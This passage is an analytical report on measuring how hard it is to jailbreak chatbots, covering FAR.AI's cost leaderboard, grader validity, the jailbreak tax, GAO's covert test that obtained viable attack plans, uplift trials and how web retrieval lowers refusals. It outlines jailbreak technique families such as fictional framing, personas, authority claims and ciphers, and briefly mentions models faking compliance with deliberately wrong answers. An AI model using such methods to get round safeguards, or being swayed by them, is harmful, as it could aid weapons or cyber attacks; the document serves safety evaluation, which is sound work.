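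Differences between companies are easier to interpret, because the same team can attack several chatbots in the same period. Davies reported in December 2025 that the latest models took his team from about 30 minutes to about five hours to jailbreak, depending on the provider. The institute found only a weak link between a model's capability and its robustness. In data from a public attack competition, scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). The competition measured success rates rather than hours, so the figure doesn't apply exactly to jailbreaking time, but Davies concludes from both sets of results that the large improvements came from companies' investment in safeguards such as separate classifiers.

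### Money

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a leaderboard that measures the difficulty of jailbreaking in dollars. Timm and colleagues began with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 are ways to present a harmful request, such as a fictional document with a gap to fill. Another 21 add something, such as a persona or a claim of authority, 17 change the text or convert it to another format, and six are scripted follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Gleave says in the interview that almost none of them works alone and that many of the best resemble social engineering more than hacking.

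Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced red-teamer had put together. The harmful requests, 360 in all, came equally from five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests whose content is harmful in itself, and half stated a harmful purpose openly. Running everything on four models would have taken more than two million tests, so they used a funnel with three stages:

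1. They tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it for that model and domain if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 different requests and kept those that worked on at least 12.
3. They tried the remaining ones on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination that worked on at least 75% of them, or 54, counted as a universal jailbreak.

An attempt counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed that the answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. This is stricter than checking whether the model began by agreeing to help, but no grader checked whether the details were correct.

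Of the random combinations, 63 were universal for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The query cost per universal jailbreak was about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Of the red-teamer's 500 combinations, 385 (77%) worked on Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones, and 231 worked on Gemini. Somebody with the same experience might therefore succeed against Grok on the first or second attempt. Neither set included a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

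These were all fixed attacks, since even the follow-up messages were the same whatever the model replied. The results for Claude therefore agree with Franco's, but fixed attacks still worked on Grok and Gemini, which suggests they have stopped working only on models from the companies that have done the most to block them.

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. The leaderboard does give a request about toxic industrial chemicals the same weight as one about chemical warfare agents, which is a reason not to treat the 249 finds as a measure of danger. But differences in severity do little to explain why the same requests and attacks produced no finds on two competitors' models.

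### How the dollar figure works

An average of $58 per find is not quite what an attacker would pay, because an attacker may need only one jailbreak and can stop there. For this reason Timm and colleagues also published a second calculation. It assumes an attacker who takes combinations from the pool in random order, screens each on eight requests, and gives those that succeed on at least half of them a full test of 103. The full test is large enough to have an 80% chance of recognising a jailbreak that works 85% of the time, while limiting to 5% the chance of accepting one that works only 75% of the time. The expected cost is then

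cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × *N*/*W* × *D*

Here *c* is the average price of a query and *s* is the share of combinations that pass the screen. *N* is the number of combinations in the pool, and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker tries *N*/*W* combinations before finding one that does. *D* corrects for near-duplicates.

Suppose a query costs 5 cents, one combination in ten passes the screen and one in 50 passes both tests. Each combination then takes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries, and the attacker tries 50 combinations. That is 875 queries, which cost about $44. If *D* is 2, the cost doubles to $88.

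The last factor is debatable. An attacker drawing at random from this pool would find a working combination just as quickly whether the ones that work are ten variations on one idea or ten different ideas, because the speed depends only on how many work. Timm and colleagues are right that ten variations on one idea expose a model less, but the correction is better understood as an allowance for attackers whose own collection might not include that idea. This makes the result more of a robustness score than a forecast of an attacker's effort.

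By this calculation, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 in the chemical domain and $206 in cyber, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581. Neither model had a find in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok in cyber and calls it the model's weakest domain. The $24 is an average per find, and by that measure cyber is Grok's cheapest domain, although it is the most expensive outside biology by the calculation used here. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as one that worked in every domain, whereas the technical report counts any jailbreak that works in at least one.

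The cost also depends on the attacker's method. Without the quick screen, it rises from $102 to $719 for Grok in the chemical domain and from $581 to $6,200 for Gemini in cyber. Timm and colleagues also varied the other assumptions, and the order of the models stayed the same, so the order is much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

All these prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The formula counts only the cost of queries, not the labour of building the toolkit or the trouble of replacing accounts that a company closes. But somebody with one harmful question doesn't need a method that works on 75% of 72 questions, and could stop much sooner. Gleave suggests in the interview that people may underrate such narrow jailbreaks.

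### What finding nothing shows

The entry for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is "more than $14,200". This is a lower bound rather than a price, because no jailbreak was found.

If a share *p* of all possible combinations worked, the chance that 1,500 independent random trials would all fail is (1 − *p*)^1500, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.2%. Finding no jailbreaks in 1,500 such trials therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above roughly 0.2%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. The red-teamer's 500 combinations were not random, so it is safer to count only the other 1,000, which raises the limit to 0.3%. In a space of 100 million combinations, up to 300,000 working jailbreaks could still exist.

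Timm and colleagues use the same reasoning to calculate a bound in dollars, substituting three for *W* in the formula. The bound is $14,200 for every model and domain without a find, including Grok and Gemini in biology. These identical figures are odd, because the formula uses each model's own price per query, and those prices differ. They don't show that Grok is as hard to jailbreak in biology as Claude is.

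FAR.AI's headline claim that costs varied "over a hundredfold" compares an average cost per find with a lower bound from the second calculation. When both figures come from the second calculation, the bound is about 139 times Grok's cost in the chemical domain and 69 times in cyber. The true ratios could be much larger, so the claim may well be right, but the published data do not establish it for every domain.

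Human reviewers checked 600 answers and found that the graders had also missed 24% of the real successes overall and 20 of 60 in biology. If the graders missed a third of the successes for every biology jailbreak, one that always worked would score only 67% and fail the 75% test. The misses cannot have been that uniform, because ten biology jailbreaks passed for the older Grok 4.3. Still, because of these misses, the absence of biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence. The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI are less likely to be due to missed successes, because the reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 answers from those companies' earlier models.

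The larger limitation is that the $14,200 applies to only one way of searching. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, and present the test as a minimum that any leading model should pass. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, yet the UK AI Security Institute had produced one in six hours. Even at $500 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000. Penligent, a security company, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those attacks before launch, so FAR.AI was testing a better-protected version, but the institute expected further work to uncover similar attacks.

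### Models released since September

Companies have replaced most of the models in these tests, and much of the evidence on the newer ones comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused a high share of a fixed set of jailbreaks, more than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol did. The comparison favours GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI's attacker models generated those jailbreaks to beat the older models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which reduces the chance that GPT-6 Astra had only learned to recognise them. The adaptive test is more convincing, and GPT-6 Astra again improved on earlier models against attackers that differed from those used in training. OpenAI ran both tests without the classifiers that protect the public service, so neither measures how much effort a ChatGPT user would need.

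Google reported 99.5% jailbreak resistance for Gemini 4 Argon in November. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), the accompanying benchmark concerns robots. The result therefore isn't evidence against FAR.AI's findings about Gemini 3.1 Pro and weapons.

Independent rankings give mixed evidence on how easily Grok can be jailbroken. In July, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, scored Claude Sonnet 5 at 93 and Grok 4.3 at 16 on its security index, although leading models were converging in capability. Those scores were broadly in line with FAR.AI's results. A later version of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 third with 93.3, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 and close to the top score. Grok's developer may have greatly improved its safeguards in a few months. The index may also weight attacks or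 subjects differently from FAR.AI, which found Grok 4.5 still the weakest of its four models. Until somebody repeats FAR.AI's test on the newer model, the claim that Grok is easy to jailbreak applies only to Grok as it was in July.

### How "easy" and "seven hours" can both be true

Davies says that companies often release a model whose documentation makes it look very robust, and people quickly post toxic answers from it on social media. The documentation and the posts can both be accurate, because companies concentrated their strongest safeguards on a narrow set of biological requests and the people posting screenshots were asking about something else. On one model, his team needed about five hours for a universal jailbreak in biology and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

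Companies developed safeguards for biology first for practical reasons. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave says that companies' early commitments focused on biology and that a new set of safeguards takes about a year to prepare. Sensitive knowledge is also easier to separate from ordinary knowledge in biology than in chemistry, where much of it has common industrial uses. The distinction is even harder to make in cybersecurity, because the code for an attack can look very much like the code for a legitimate driver.

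The two claims also often refer to different achievements. A screenshot shows that a chatbot gave one bad answer. The institute stops timing only when a specialist has a universal method, one that works across a range of requests and produces answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A screenshot is enough for somebody who wants to embarrass a company, but somebody attempting a long technical project would need something closer to the universal method.

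Finally, only the first person has to spend the seven hours it took to discover the jailbreak. If that person posts it and 10,000 people copy it before the company notices, the discovery time averages about two and a half seconds per person. If the inventor keeps it private, everyone else still faces the seven hours. The institute's 10-minute result came from copying an attack that was already public. How long a jailbreak stays easy for the public therefore depends on how soon the company learns of it and how well the fix covers close variations, neither of which is measured by discovery time.

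## Checking whether the answers would help anyone do harm

A chatbot's answer to a harmful request may be useless to the person who asked. It may be wrong, too vague to act on, or correct and complete but available to anyone on the first page of a search. Measures of the cost and time needed to find a jailbreak mostly do not account for these possibilities. FAR.AI's graders, for instance, did not check whether the harmful details in an answer were right.

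An estimate of the danger to the public should give much more weight to answers that work. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of definitions of success, from any answer that isn't a refusal to one that is correct, complete and usable. Most published success rates use a definition somewhere between these two, which depends on the grader.

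### How automated graders decide

Early studies counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply did not begin with a stock refusal phrase. This test was easy to run, but it also counted replies that rambled or changed the subject as successes. Most researchers now have a language model grade the answer.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six graders that recur in recent research. HarmBench is a model trained to recognise whether an answer is an example of a described harmful behaviour. JailbreakBench uses a general-purpose model to give a single verdict. JailbreakRadar passes an answer that stays on the subject, adds something to the prompt, and either provides some of the requested information or expresses willingness to provide it. StrongReject scores refusals as zero and other answers on how specific and convincing they are. JADES splits the request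 into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each. JailMeter picks out the relevant parts of the answer and judges whether they amount to a reasonably complete reply, so a willing but half-finished answer could easily fail JailMeter and pass JailbreakRadar.

Mu tested all six on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. On the first set, which had 400 answers, JADES matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongReject 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%. JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar did noticeably worse.

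The second set was harder because it contained no refusals. People had judged 73 of its 330 answers successful, so a grader that called every answer a failure would have matched their judgments 78% of the time. JailbreakBench matched them 85.5% of the time. Its precision and recall imply that it marked about 85 answers as successes, including about 30 that people had judged failures, and missed about 18 that people had judged successful. Because these errors partly cancel out, JailbreakBench would have reported an attack success rate of 26% instead of 22%. An evaluator using it to find out which jailbreaks worked would still have been wrong about roughly 48 answers.

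Even the ranking of the graders is uncertain. Wu and colleagues ran JADES and StrongReject on 262 of the answers in Mu's first set, leaving out those that people had called partial successes. They found 81.3% agreement for JADES and 92.0% for StrongReject, which reverses Mu's order. Mu had run both graders on an uncensored version of the open-weight model Qwen, while Wu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The different model and the missing partial successes may each explain some of the change. Two studies that report using the same grader may not have measured the same thing.

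### Convincing answers that are wrong

A grader can agree with human labels and still be wrong, because a person reading a fluent answer about chemistry may not know whether the procedure would work. Wu and colleagues therefore tested graders on answers they had reason to think were wrong. They took 154 from an earlier experiment in which language models had faked compliance by giving answers with deliberate mistakes instead of refusing. They also took 137 how-to procedures from wikiHow and rearranged the steps. Some of the new orders still worked, while others put a step before one it depended on, such as running a program before installing it.

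The SEAV paper compares its own grader, SEAV, with five existing approaches. SEAV splits an answer into steps, looks each one up on the web, checks their order, and then scores whether somebody could follow the whole procedure. The last two columns of the table cover only the procedures that each grader had accepted in their original order.

| Grader | Deliberately false answers it passed | Verdicts that changed when the new order could not work | Verdicts that changed when the new order was fine |
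|---|---|---|---|
| A single verdict from a model | 57.8% | 71.9% | 26.6% |
| The same, with web search | 57.1% | 81.7% | 13.3% |
| StrongReject | 95.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| JADES | 79.2% | 15.8% | 10.5% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% | 16.9% | 7.8% |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 61.0% | 9.6% |

StrongReject and JADES, the two graders that agreed best with people in Mu's study, accepted most of the false answers. StrongReject fairly clearly did so because it rewards answers for being specific and convincing, and a well-made false answer is both. Giving the graders web access barely changed how many false answers they accepted.

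SEAV did better but still passed two in five. When Wu and colleagues replaced Gemini with GLM-5, SEAV passed only 18.2%. That improvement is larger than SEAV's lead over the next-best approach, so the choice of model may matter more than the method. Nobody checked the 154 answers individually for mistakes, so a few may have been usable. The single verdict with web search detected unworkable orders more often than SEAV did, but it had accepted only 60 of the 137 correct procedures, while SEAV had accepted 136.

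Wu and colleagues also applied SEAV to 245 step-by-step answers that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. SEAV rejected 58 of them, or 24%. The share ranged from none of the 77 answers in one benchmark to 26 of 51 in another. These rejections are disagreements with the earlier labels, not confirmed errors. SEAV can also be too lenient because it mainly checks the steps that are present, so an instruction like "drill a hole" could pass without specifying the hole's location or size. The true share of useless answers among reported successes could be higher or lower than 24%, but it is probably not small.

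SEAV accepts a step when it finds web pages that support it, so it favours answers whose steps are all already online. A correct step that appears nowhere online would probably fail. SEAV can therefore filter out much nonsense, but it cannot show whether an answer gives a person anything they could not find with a search engine.

### The jailbreak tax

Evaluators can avoid judging harmful answers altogether by giving a jailbroken model harmless questions with known answers. If the jailbreak makes the model worse at those, it probably makes the model worse at harmful questions of similar difficulty. The loss is called the jailbreak tax:

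jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

A model that answers 80% of questions correctly without a jailbreak and 60% with one pays a tax of 20/80, or 25%.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how much accuracy five Claude models lost under 28 jailbreaks on five multiple-choice biology benchmarks. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points). Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost an average of 7.7% (7.1 percentage points) when thinking for the maximum time allowed.

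Most of the difference seems to come from whether the model could decipher the question. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, and Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode them, so it couldn't address the biology question. Opus models could decode ciphers that Haiku couldn't. As models improve, disguising a question to get past the safeguards will therefore do less to reduce the usefulness of the answers to an attacker.

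Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that needed reasoning than on those that mostly needed recall. Across all the models, the loss averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needed the most reasoning, and 12.0% on a benchmark of biological knowledge. Longer and more elaborate jailbreaks also tended to reduce accuracy more. The strongest automated attack in the study got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers nearly every time and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%.

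An attacker may be choosing between jailbreaking a strong model and using a weaker one that needs no jailbreak. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 was on average more accurate on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 was without a jailbreak. Someone who can jailbreak the best available model is therefore likely to get better answers from it than from a model a generation or two older that answers without one.

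These results don't show how useful a jailbroken model would be for a long project. In a preliminary test on an agent task, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues ran that test on a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without refusing, so the loss came from the jailbreaks themselves rather than from refusals. Small mistakes accumulating over many steps may explain the loss. The 40% and 7.7% figures come from different sets of jailbreaks and different tasks, so they are only roughly comparable.

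The choice of jailbreaks also limits how widely the 7.7% applies. Most of the 28 do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, and all of them wrap the question in a fixed template. The set therefore leaves out attacks in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, such as the tree search that did best in Franco's tests of Claude. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work by Nikolić and colleagues that found a tax of over 90% for some attacks of that type on older models. Rewriting can change the question as well as the wording, so the model may answer something the attacker didn't ask. The tax for jailbreaks found by rewriting therefore needs to be measured separately.

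### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

In spring 2026 GAO ran a more practical test of chatbots' answers. Its investigators posed as members of the public, tried to get attack plans from four chatbots, and then found out whether the plans were realistic. GAO published its report on the test, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 18 November.

GAO chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used chatbots in the United States as of April 2026. With experts' advice, it selected two scenarios, a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and did not publish the assignments.

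*AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), gives the most detailed account of the procedure. The investigators used ordinary individual accounts under invented identities, posing as people who knew little about AI. They started on free plans and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits. Their opening prompts came from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, and all four chatbots refused them. The investigators then chose each follow-up based on the last reply. They planned to stop a test once they had information that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours without any.

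All four tests produced such information in under 12 hours. GAO reports that its prompts triggered safeguards on every service, but its investigators bypassed them with common techniques. The answers included specific targets and methods. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the investigators' account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the conversations the following day, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or a fault.

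The investigators then checked the plans in ways that automated graders cannot. They took them to a bomb squad commander and an official at an association of electric companies, located suggested materials in shops, checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities, and visited suggested sites. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO did not verify every step, for reasons of safety and time. It used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out the plan, not that the attack would succeed.

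This is much better evidence that chatbots can give correct and usable answers than a grader's score is. It is weaker evidence of uplift, because GAO said "the information wasn't new". The danger GAO describes is speed and convenience, since the chatbots assembled the information into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

But GAO did not have a comparison group try to produce the same plans with a search engine, so "weeks or months" is a judgement. It may be a good one, since GAO consulted people who know the subject, but a capable investigator with a browser might have needed only three days. The investigators were also professionals, despite their invented identities. They knew how to recognise a promising answer, while a real novice might have followed a bad one.

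ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO ran the experiment only once on each platform. All four tests succeeded, but that would happen one time in 16 even if each had only a 50% chance of success. The results also cannot be used to rank the companies, because each chatbot was tested on only one of two scenarios, and one that failed on the electrical grid might have refused to help with explosives.

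### What the companies replied

All four companies told GAO they had improved their products since the test. GAO tested only the spring versions, so its results don't show whether the improvements work. Anthropic said it designs its safeguards assuming that any one of them can fail, and it objected to how GAO's report compared models, as FedScoop reports.

OpenAI's reply was more specific. By Brinsa's account, the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three fell short of its current policy. A 0.9% failure rate would be an excellent benchmark result, but in those same conversations GAO obtained a plan that it judged viable.

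The two findings can both be right. The three responses may have contained everything that mattered, or the investigators may have put together much of the plan from responses that OpenAI's policy allows. The difference matters for OpenAI because better refusals would fix only the first problem. A count of responses is not enough to determine which explanation is correct, and outsiders cannot check because GAO withheld the prompts and the details of the answers for safety reasons.

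Walsh described a similar exchange with an unnamed company. Its representatives had sorted more than 300 of GAO's prompts by the response they received. Roughly a third got harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected towards something less harmful. Walsh said this was almost showing off the safeguards, but his investigators had still got what they wanted. His argument is the stronger one as far as harm is concerned, because an attacker needs only one usable plan and doesn't mind getting several hundred unhelpful replies first. For the same reason, an evaluator should judge the whole conversation as well as each answer.

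The test has prompted Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested it, to prepare hearings for the new Congress in January, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). Hassan said that a terrorist could log on and leave with a concrete playbook in under 12 hours. GAO's results support that claim for skilled investigators using the spring 2026 versions of the chatbots, but they do not show how much time a chatbot would save a terrorist.

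### Trials with a comparison group

Measuring uplift requires a trial in which one group uses a model, another uses only the web, and both attempt the same task. The best-known recent trials are about biology, and their results differ sharply depending on whether participants worked on paper or in a laboratory.

Anthropic ran a small trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten people. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who could also use Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, and a group using the less capable Sonnet 4 scored 42%. Because the groups were small, the margins of error are wide, about 13 points either way for the 25% and 63% scores. The participants also didn't have to find a jailbreak or work with answers made worse by one, so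 a member of the public using the deployed chatbot would probably have gained less.

A larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four sets with results from experts using the internet, the novices with models did better than the experts. About 90% of participants said the models' safeguards had given them little difficulty. The models often scored higher by themselves than the novices did with their help, so the novices did not make full use of them.

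The results were quite different when novices had to do physical laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone while they attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the group without. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

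This result doesn't prove that the models made no difference, because the percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other, far too few to reliably detect even a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have made success somewhat less likely or much more likely.

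The most likely explanation for the contrast is that written advice helps most with written tasks. A novice can copy a correct answer into a test, but knowing that cells need a sterile dish doesn't give them the manual skill to grow cells. A high score on a written test may therefore overstate the danger of projects that depend on practical skill. It is less likely to do so for fraud or hacking, where the text or code a model produces may be most of the work. None of these three trials tested fraud or hacking.

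The trials also leave open how large the uplift is today. Hong and colleagues ran theirs between June and August 2025, and the models available now are far more capable. None of the trials measured the whole path a member of the public would take, from jailbreaking a deployed chatbot to completing a harmful task with its help. Anthropic removed the need to jailbreak, and Zhang and colleagues recorded mainly that participants had not found this step troublesome. GAO's investigators did get past the safeguards of deployed chatbots, but they had no comparison group. A trial that gave GAO's scenarios to two groups of novices, one with a chatbot and one with a search engine, would come closer to an answer, although a web-only group is becoming harder to arrange because search engines now answer many queries with text from a language model.

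## Testing the model with web search and browsing switched on

A year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, its researchers Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) described in *WebGPT* a version of GPT-3, an earlier language model, that they had trained to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what it found. It could search Microsoft's Bing and follow links, but it could not fill in forms. With forms, they wrote, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer, and the training would probably have reinforced this behavior. They considered the risk from their model very low, but argued that as models become more capable, developers should have to meet a higher standard of proof before giving them web access.

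That concern was about what a model might do by itself. When OpenAI launched plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, it also warned that they could increase "the capabilities of bad actors who would defraud, mislead, or abuse others". It relied partly on Bing's safe mode to keep problematic content out of what the browser fetched. Neither document measured how much web access affects misuse.

### What reading the web changes

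Web access gives a model facts it did not learn in training, which OpenAI described as information that is "too recent, too personal, or too specific" for the training data. Fraudsters need this kind of information. Someone writing a fake invoice, for example, wants to know who currently runs the accounts department. The chemistry of explosives changes much more slowly, so a model that learned it in training may gain less from a search.

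Reading the web can also make a model less likely to refuse. Results from 2021 hint at this, although the questions were harmless. GPT-3, prompted to be cautious, answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions in a test about common misconceptions, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer. Nakano and colleagues had trained WebGPT to answer questions, so browsing alone may not explain the difference.

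Finally, a model that browses the web reads text written by strangers, some of whom may have included instructions for it. The user is then usually the one at risk, so this needs a separate test from the other two.

### The comparison to run

To measure how much search helps someone with bad intentions, an evaluator should send the same harmful requests to the same model with search on and off, keeping the system prompt, filters and account type unchanged. The evaluator should score how often the model answers separately from how usable its answers are. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 harmful requests with search off, and five of the answers are usable. With search on, it answers 20, and 16 are usable. That is 3.2 times as many usable answers, because the model answers twice as many requests and the usable share of its answers rises from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6. Better refusal training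 could reverse the increase in answers, but it would not reverse the improvement in their quality.

The evaluator should also record whether the model searched, because a model that refuses immediately reads no web pages. Switching search on usually adds instructions for using it, and those instructions alone may affect refusals. Pasting the text of a page into a chat with search off helps separate the effect of the text from the effect of the tool.

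### No retrieval, Wikipedia and the open web

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on five models. Four were small open-weight models with three to seven billion parameters, and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each model answered without retrieval, with a Wikipedia search tool, and with open-web search tools.

Retrieval did make the answers more accurate. On harmless questions about material in Wikipedia, Meta's Llama 3.2 scored 2.15 out of 5 for accuracy without retrieval and 2.95 with it. On questions about the wider web, its score rose from 3.30 to 3.59 or 3.68, depending on the software that ran the search.

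The harmful requests came from XSTest, which has 200 unsafe questions, and SafeArena, which has 250 harmful tasks such as spreading misinformation or harassing somebody. The table averages the results for the five models, which used the same agent software for Wikipedia and the open web. Another language model graded the answers, and the best safety score is 5.

| Setting | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, SafeArena | Safety score, XSTest | Safety score, SafeArena |
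|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 97% | 84% | 4.91 | 4.54 |
| Wikipedia | 80% | 63% | 4.53 | 3.96 |
| Open web | 78% | 61% | 4.58 | 3.81 |

Nearly all of the fall in refusals occurred with access to Wikipedia alone, and access to the rest of the web lowered refusals by only about two more points. This suggests that dangerous websites are not the main cause, since Wikipedia has relatively little operational detail about crime. A further experiment on Llama supports this. Retrieving a single document noticeably lowered its refusal rate, and retrieving ten documents at each of four steps lowered it only slightly more. Better search queries, which found about three times as many relevant documents, did not make the model less safe.

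Yu and colleagues also compared these agents with "uncensored" versions of the open-weight models, modified to remove their tendency to refuse. They conclude that a model with its safety training intact often behaves less safely with retrieval than an uncensored model without it. This is true mostly on their tests for social bias. On XSTest and SafeArena, none of the agents in the main experiment refused less often than the uncensored version of the same model. In a supplementary test, however, Llama refused only 36% of the SafeArena tasks when it used a tool that searched Wikipedia by meaning instead of by keyword, compared with 54% for the uncensored Llama.

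When the system prompt told the agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and again before answering, the average refusal rate on SafeArena with the open web rose from 61% to 70%, still below the 84% without retrieval.

Larger models lost less. Yu and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test on four sizes of Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google:

| Gemma version | Refusals on XSTest, without and with Wikipedia | Refusals on SafeArena, without and with Wikipedia |
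|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 99% and 68% | 82% and 24% |
| 4 billion | 99% and 78% | 90% and 59% |
| 12 billion | 99% and 87% | 92% and 57% |
| 27 billion | 100% and 94% | 91% and 70% |

Yu and colleagues emphasise that the gap persisted at every size. It also shrank as the models got larger, from 31 points to six on XSTest and from 58 to 21 on SafeArena. The largest Gemma is much weaker than the models behind today's popular chatbots, so these figures give some reason to expect a smaller effect in ChatGPT or Claude, but they can't show how small.

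The experiment has the problem with instructions mentioned above, because the agents received text and instructions together. Yu and colleagues suggest that both may matter. A retrieved document may lead the model to treat the task as summarising information, and an instruction to retrieve and answer may outweigh the instruction to be safe.

### Separating the page from the tool

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) designed an experiment to separate these causes. They took 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set and collected 1,405 real web pages on the same subjects, none of which had been tampered with. GPT-4 rated each page's stance from 1 (opposes the request or warns against it) to 5 (supplies the requested content).

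The experimenters then gave the requests to eight open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, under four conditions. They chose the page themselves and saved a copy of it, so differences in what a model might have searched for could not affect the results. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Condition | What the model receives | Average harmfulness |
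|---|---|---|
| Control | The harmful request alone | 1.80 |
| Inline | The request with the page's text pasted in, and no tool | 2.47 |
| DEFER | A harmless instruction to fetch the page, then the harmful request in the next message | 2.44 |
| Agent | The harmful request and the instruction to fetch the page in a single message | 2.66 |

The share of answers scoring 3 or above, which count as successes for the attacker, rose from 28.7% in the Control condition to 47.1% in the Agent condition.

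Pasting the text in, without any tool, raised the average by 0.67, more than three quarters of the full rise of 0.86. Anyone with a chat-only model can copy a web page into the conversation, so most of this weakening of refusals doesn't require web access. Web access saves the user from having to find and copy the page.

### The equation

Nawal and colleagues summarise the rise in harmfulness over the Control condition as a sum of three terms:

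ΔH = α + βB + γs

Here α is the rise from having a page on the subject, even one that argues against the request. *B* is 1 if the model fetches the page in response to the harmful request and 0 if it fetched the page beforehand, so β is the further rise from fetching the page while handling the request. The page's stance, *s*, runs from 0 if the page opposes the request to 1 if it supplies what the request asks for, and γ is the difference in effect between those extremes.

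The tool-use term comes from comparing Agent with DEFER. The two conditions use the same tool and the same page, and differ in when the model fetches it:

β = 2.66 − 2.44 = 0.22

On a scale with a four-point range, that is a modest effect, about a quarter of the total rise. Nawal and colleagues call it commitment bias. They argue that a model that has already begun to act on a harmful request, by fetching the page, is less likely to refuse it. They checked whether DEFER works only because an extra message gives the model another chance to refuse. Adding a harmless exchange at the start of the Agent condition lowered harmfulness by only about a third as much as DEFER did, so the extra message is at most part of the explanation.

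The Agent average was 2.25 with opposing pages and 2.91 with the most helpful ones, so γ, the stance term, is 0.66. An opposing page in the Agent condition raised harmfulness by 2.25 − 1.80 = 0.45. For such a page the equation reduces to α + β, so α is about 0.45 − 0.22 = 0.23.

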